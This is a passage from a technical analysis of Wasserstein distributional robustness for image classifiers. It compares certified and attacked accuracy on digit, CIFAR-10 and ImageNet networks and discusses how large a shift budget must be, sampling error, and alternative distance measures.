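Published results at a single radius are enough for a rough version of this check. Let $c$ be the certified accuracy at radius ε and $A$ the accuracy under attack at the same radius. The certified inputs cost at least ε each to move, and those the attack fooled cost at most ε. Therefore

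$$e + \min\!\left(1 - e - A, \; \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\right) \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; 1 - c + \frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}$$

The table applies this to the networks that Melis and colleagues trained by adversarial distillation. Each cell gives the floor and the ceiling.

| Network | Clean error | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | 0.8% | 1.5–2.5% | 1.5–11.5% | 1.5–26.5% |
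| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 1.2% | 1.5–6.4% | 4.5–9.4% | 5.4–14.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 20.8% | 32–48% | 32–100% | 32–100% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 46.3% | 50–67% | 63–96% | 63–100% |

The bound is informative on digits. An adversary who changes the images by 0.01 on average, or 2.6 brightness levels, provably cannot make the second network fail more than 9.4% of the time. The same average change raises the failure probability of the ordinary digit networks described above to between 27% and 78%.

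The gap between floor and ceiling is much wider in the CIFAR-10 rows, even though the last network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within one percentage point. Certified accuracy at one radius doesn't show how far the remaining inputs are from failure, so the ceiling must be computed as if they were all at distance zero. Running the same verifier on those inputs at smaller radii would lower the ceiling, but the floor at θ = 0.001 would still be 50%.

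### Accuracy under Wasserstein attacks

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also attacked large networks directly within a Wasserstein ball in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. They used the type-2 ball, which limits the root-mean-square distance that images move rather than the average distance. Their attack is a form of PGD that moves all test images at once. Images with larger gradients take larger steps, and a projection then scales all the movements to keep the whole set within the ball.

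The attack's strength depended heavily on the loss. With a standard loss for PGD, the attack wasted budget on images that the network already misclassified, and accuracy stayed at 79.0% on average. Bai and colleagues changed the loss to ignore such images, and accuracy fell to 45.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack, which may move each image by at most 8/255, left accuracy at 57.7%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 61.7% under the type-2 attack and 75.8% under AutoAttack.

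Two networks with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ widely under the type-2 attack. At 8/255, one large network trained on extra data kept 66.6% accuracy under the ordinary attack and 48.0% under the type-2 attack. Another, trained on 100 million synthetic images, kept 66.1% and 59.3%. The two networks have about the same number of inputs within 8/255 of failure, but the distances to failure differ, both for those inputs and for the rest.

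These figures could be improved considerably, because the attack moves all of each image's probability together and doesn't solve the knapsack problem. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack into two stages. First, a search finds a nearby failure for each image. For each of the most likely wrong labels, it takes steps of a quarter of the budget in the direction that helps that label most, then bisects the last step to find where the prediction changes. A linear program then decides how much of each image's probability to move, which for a type-1 ball amounts to the greedy calculation.

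The table shows the lowest accuracy that any attack in their comparison reached on some of the networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | Clean | Type ∞ | Type 2 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.7% | 73.8% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 92.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2022) | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
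| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (2020) | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0% |

Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, the worst-case failure probability at an average shift of 8/255 is at least 71.5%. The best ImageNet network in the comparison, a Swin-L transformer, fell from 78.6% clean accuracy to 16.4% under the type-1 attack at 4/255. At average shifts this large, the attacks already show that the worst-case failure probability is too high for a useful guarantee, so better verification of these networks would not help.

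All the figures from the new search may depend on whether Le and colleagues' code keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Their printed algorithm has no step that does this, and their definitions allow any real values. If the code doesn't enforce the range either, some of the failures may not be valid images, and the true worst case could be somewhat better.

On the 2023 WideResNet-28-10, the older attack missed much of the possible loss in accuracy. Under type 2, it left 52.3% accuracy when it moved each image whole. Accuracy fell to 39.3% when the same attack only found candidate failures, which were then bisected before the weights were optimised, and to 34.7% with the new search. On the most robust network, however, the new search left 76.1% under type ∞, while an existing attack left 73.8%. Taking the nearest failure that any attack found would therefore lower the type-1 figure further.

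These results also allow a check of the log-normal formula on a network far too large for a complete verifier. The square of a log-normal quantity is log-normal too, so without clean error the worst case for a type-2 ball is

$$p_2(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(2\sigma + \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\theta^2}{m^2 e^{\sigma^2}}\right)\right)$$

For the most robust network, a mean of 0.085 and σ = 0.78 reproduce the new search's type-1 and type-∞ accuracies, after allowing for the clean error. The formula then predicts a type-2 accuracy of 41.3%, and Le and colleagues measured 42.6%, so the log-normal shape seems about right for this network's attack distances, at least away from the lower tail. The same values would give a type-1 floor of about 13% at θ = 0.001 and 40% at θ = 0.01. Both floors are extrapolations, and the first depends on the lower tail, where the log-normal is least reliable.

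Training against Wasserstein attacks can help somewhat. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 passes over the training data. Accuracy under their type-2 attack at 8/255 started between 43.0% and 53.2% and rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. For the three networks originally trained with extra or synthetic data, accuracy under the ordinary attack fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The evaluation used an older attack that moves images whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under the stronger one.

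### Bounds that look similar but are not ceilings

The 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues also estimates a lower bound on accuracy from how fast the worst-case loss grows at small budgets. This takes about half a second per hundred images for most architectures, compared with several minutes for AutoAttack. However, the bound holds only in the limit of small budgets. At 8/255 it exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, which a valid lower bound cannot do, so it can't replace certified distances in the ceiling calculation.

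A bound on the worst-case loss can't replace a bound on the worst-case failure probability either. Much of the work on Wasserstein robustness concerns the largest average cross-entropy within the ball, because training can minimise it. Le and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as the worst-case failure probability only if the loss takes one value for every correct answer and a larger one for every error, apart from an offset that depends on the label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because it also depends on confidence. They construct a classifier that almost always fails in the worst case but has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that never fails. The one that never fails is right by only a tiny margin, while the other is very confident wherever it is right. They also found two trained CIFAR-10 networks where the one with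 higher accuracy under attack had the higher worst-case cross-entropy, for all three types of ball.

### How large θ has to be for real shifts

Whether a budget of 0.01 is large depends on how the classifier's inputs will shift. Suppose a new camera makes every image brighter by $b$, without pushing any pixel value past the maximum. Matching each image with its brighter copy shows that the Wasserstein distance in ℓ∞ is at most $b$. It can't be less, because moving an image by some ℓ∞ distance changes its average pixel value by at most that distance, and the average over the whole set rises by $b$. This shift therefore needs a budget θ of exactly $b$.

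For other changes, the average size of the change is always a large enough budget. The table compares a few of these changes with the worst case for a network with a mean distance of 0.05 and σ = 0.5, again for images with 3,072 values.

| Change to every image | θ in ℓ∞ | $p(\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Storing each value with 6 bits instead of 8 | 0.008 | 31% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of one level | 0.015 | 48% |
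| Brightness up by 5 levels | 0.020 | 59% |
| Brightness up by 10 levels | 0.039 | 90% |
| Shifting a black-and-white digit by one pixel | about 1 | 100% |

The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.004 but needs a budget of 0.015, because ℓ∞ measures the largest of 3,072 random changes, which is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. The one-pixel shift turns some black pixels white, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change. None of these changes would matter to a person, yet the budgets they need cover much or all of the range in which $p(\theta)$ is below 100%.

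New images of the same kind are even farther away. Any transport plan from the test set to the training set must move each test image at least the distance to its nearest training image. Two handwritten threes almost never cover exactly the same pixels, and a single pixel that is white in one and black in the other makes their ℓ∞ distance 1. Two different photographs also nearly always differ by a large amount in at least one pixel. The failure bound is therefore vacuous for any Wasserstein ball around the test set that is wide enough to include the training set, even if the classifier labels nearly all the images in both sets correctly.

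### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample, so one might want the ball to include the distribution it came from. Bai and colleagues quote a bound on the average Wasserstein distance between the sample and that distribution. The bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the number of values in each image. With $n = 3{,}072$, going from 10,000 images to a million lowers this factor from 0.997 to 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images.

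The slow rate comes from the volume of high-dimensional space. Suppose the true distribution were uniform on a cube with $k$ dimensions and sides of length 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius $r$ has volume $(2r)^k$, so $N$ such balls around the samples cover at most $N(2r)^k$ of the cube. The rest of the probability is farther than $r$ from every sample. Adding this up over all $r$ gives

$$W \ge \frac{k}{k+1} \cdot \frac{1}{2} N^{-1/k}$$

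For 10,000 samples, this radius is 0.003 in two dimensions, 0.017 in three, 0.18 in ten and 0.498 in 3,072. Real images occupy a small part of pixel space, so the 3,072-dimensional figure is too pessimistic for them. But even if they varied in only ten independent ways, the radius would be 0.18, which is larger than the mean distance to failure of every ordinarily trained network in this section.

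Bai and colleagues derive a guarantee for new data. In it, the probability that the sample lies farther than ε from the true distribution is at most $K e^{-KN\varepsilon^n}$, where $K$ depends on the input dimension $n$. With ε = 0.5 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, $N\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-921}$, so the guarantee is vacuous unless $K$ is astronomically large.

Fortunately, θ doesn't have to cover sampling error. In Blanchet and Murthy's formula, $p(\theta)$ depends on the data only through averages of $\max(0, 1 - \lambda d)$, and $d$ is a single number per image. The error in any such average is at most the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of $d$ in the sample and in the population. For a classifier fixed before the test images were drawn, standard statistics bound this difference with 95% confidence by

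$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}$$

whatever the number of pixels. This is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 14 points for 100. A user can therefore calculate $p(\theta)$ from the test set, add this margin, and have a bound for every distribution within θ of the true one. The budget then only needs to cover the shift itself. The margin is small for large test sets, but it is a serious cost for complete verification, where 100 images is a typical sample.

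### The objection to pixel distance

One objection to pixel distance is that it ignores the direction of a change. A brightness change and an adversarial perturbation of 10 levels have the same ℓ∞ size, but the adversary chooses the direction of each pixel's change to reduce the classifier's margin. In a linear classifier with weights $w$, raising every pixel by $b$ changes the margin by $b \sum_i w_i$, and most of the terms cancel. An adversary who changes each pixel by at most $b$ can reduce the margin by $b \sum_i |w_i|$. For 3,072 random weights, the adversary's effect is typically about 55 times as large. If such a classifier has an ℓ∞ distance to failure of 0.05, a typical brightness change would have to be 2.8 to cause an error, nearly three times the full pixel range. A trained network's weights are not random, so its ratio may be quite different, but the example shows how $p(\theta)$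 can be 90% for a shift that causes almost no errors.

The bound is still correct because $p(\theta)$ is an upper limit over all shifts of a given size. For a specific shift such as a brighter camera, measuring accuracy on brightened images gives a better answer with far less work. The bound is useful when the user doesn't know what the shift will be, or when someone may be choosing the images to cause errors.

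Keeping the true label fixed causes a further problem at large budgets. A type-1 ball does not limit how far a single image may move, and a move of 0.5 in ℓ∞ can turn an image of a truck uniform grey. It is hardly reasonable to count that grey image as a misclassified truck. The robust digit networks, with average distances near 0.3, are closest to this problem. For ordinary networks, the adversary does not move any image that far.

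### Other ways to measure the shift

The greedy theorem also holds for costs other than pixel distance, so one reply to the objection is to measure distance in a neural network's features. Two photographs of the same scene in slightly different light might then be close together. If the features are those of the classifier's own last hidden layer, the certificates become simple because the logits are linear in the features. Let $w_j$ be the output-layer weights of class $j$. The logit of the true class $y$ minus the logit of a rival $j$, divided by $\|w_y - w_j\|_2$, is then a certified lower bound on how far the features must move before $j$ can overtake $y$, and it requires no relaxation of the earlier layers.

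But distance in feature space depends on the classifier under test. Multiplying the last hidden layer's outputs by 1,000 and dividing the output weights by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it makes every distance to failure 1,000 times as large. It also makes the feature shift caused by a new camera 1,000 times as large, so a budget is meaningful only if it is measured on the same network. An adversarial perturbation too small to see can also move the features a long way, and a small feature budget then excludes the attacks that matter most for security.

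Distances measured by a separate network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity are on the same scale for every classifier. But pixel-space certificates don't carry over to these distances, because existing verifiers prove that a ball in pixel space is safe, and the images within a given perceptual distance don't form such a ball. Converting a certified pixel radius into a perceptual one would require proof that a small perceptual distance implies a small pixel distance. That implication is false if the network gives identical features to images with different pixels. If the classifier fails on one of two such images, the other's perceptual distance to failure is zero. The perceptual network may also have adversarial examples of its own, so its distances may not match what people see.

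A narrower option is to allow only a few kinds of change, such as brightness, contrast and rotation, and to measure distance by how much of each the adversary uses. The budget is then easy to interpret, and the brightness table above would no longer count pixel-by-pixel attacks. However, the bound doesn't cover changes left off the list, such as fog.

Another response is to keep pixel distance but change how the distances are combined. A type-2 ball counts the square of each distance, so long moves use up disproportionately more of the budget. For the network with mean 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the worst-case failure probability at θ = 0.01 is 37% for type 1, 19% for type 2 and 0.15% for type ∞. The greedy order and the factor-$k$ rule still hold for type 2, so the same attack distances give a lower bound on the worst case and the same certified distances give an upper bound.

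The lower figures are not automatically an improvement, because balls of different types with the same radius contain different shifts. The fair comparison gives each type the radius it needs to cover the same shift:

| Shift to cover | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image changes by 0.01 | θ = 0.01, $p$ = 37% | θ = 0.01, $p$ = 19% | θ = 0.01, $p$ = 0.15% |
| 1% of images change by 0.1 | θ = 0.001, $p$ = 6% | θ = 0.01, $p$ = 19% | θ = 0.1, $p$ = 95% |

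If every image changes by a similar small amount, as with a new camera, type ∞ gives by far the most informative bound. If a few images change a lot and the rest stay the same, as with occasional dirt on a lens, type 1 does. Type 2 needs the same radius for both shifts, so it gives the same bound for both. A user who knows only the average size of the shift has to use type 1, because that average sets no useful limit on the radius the other types would need.
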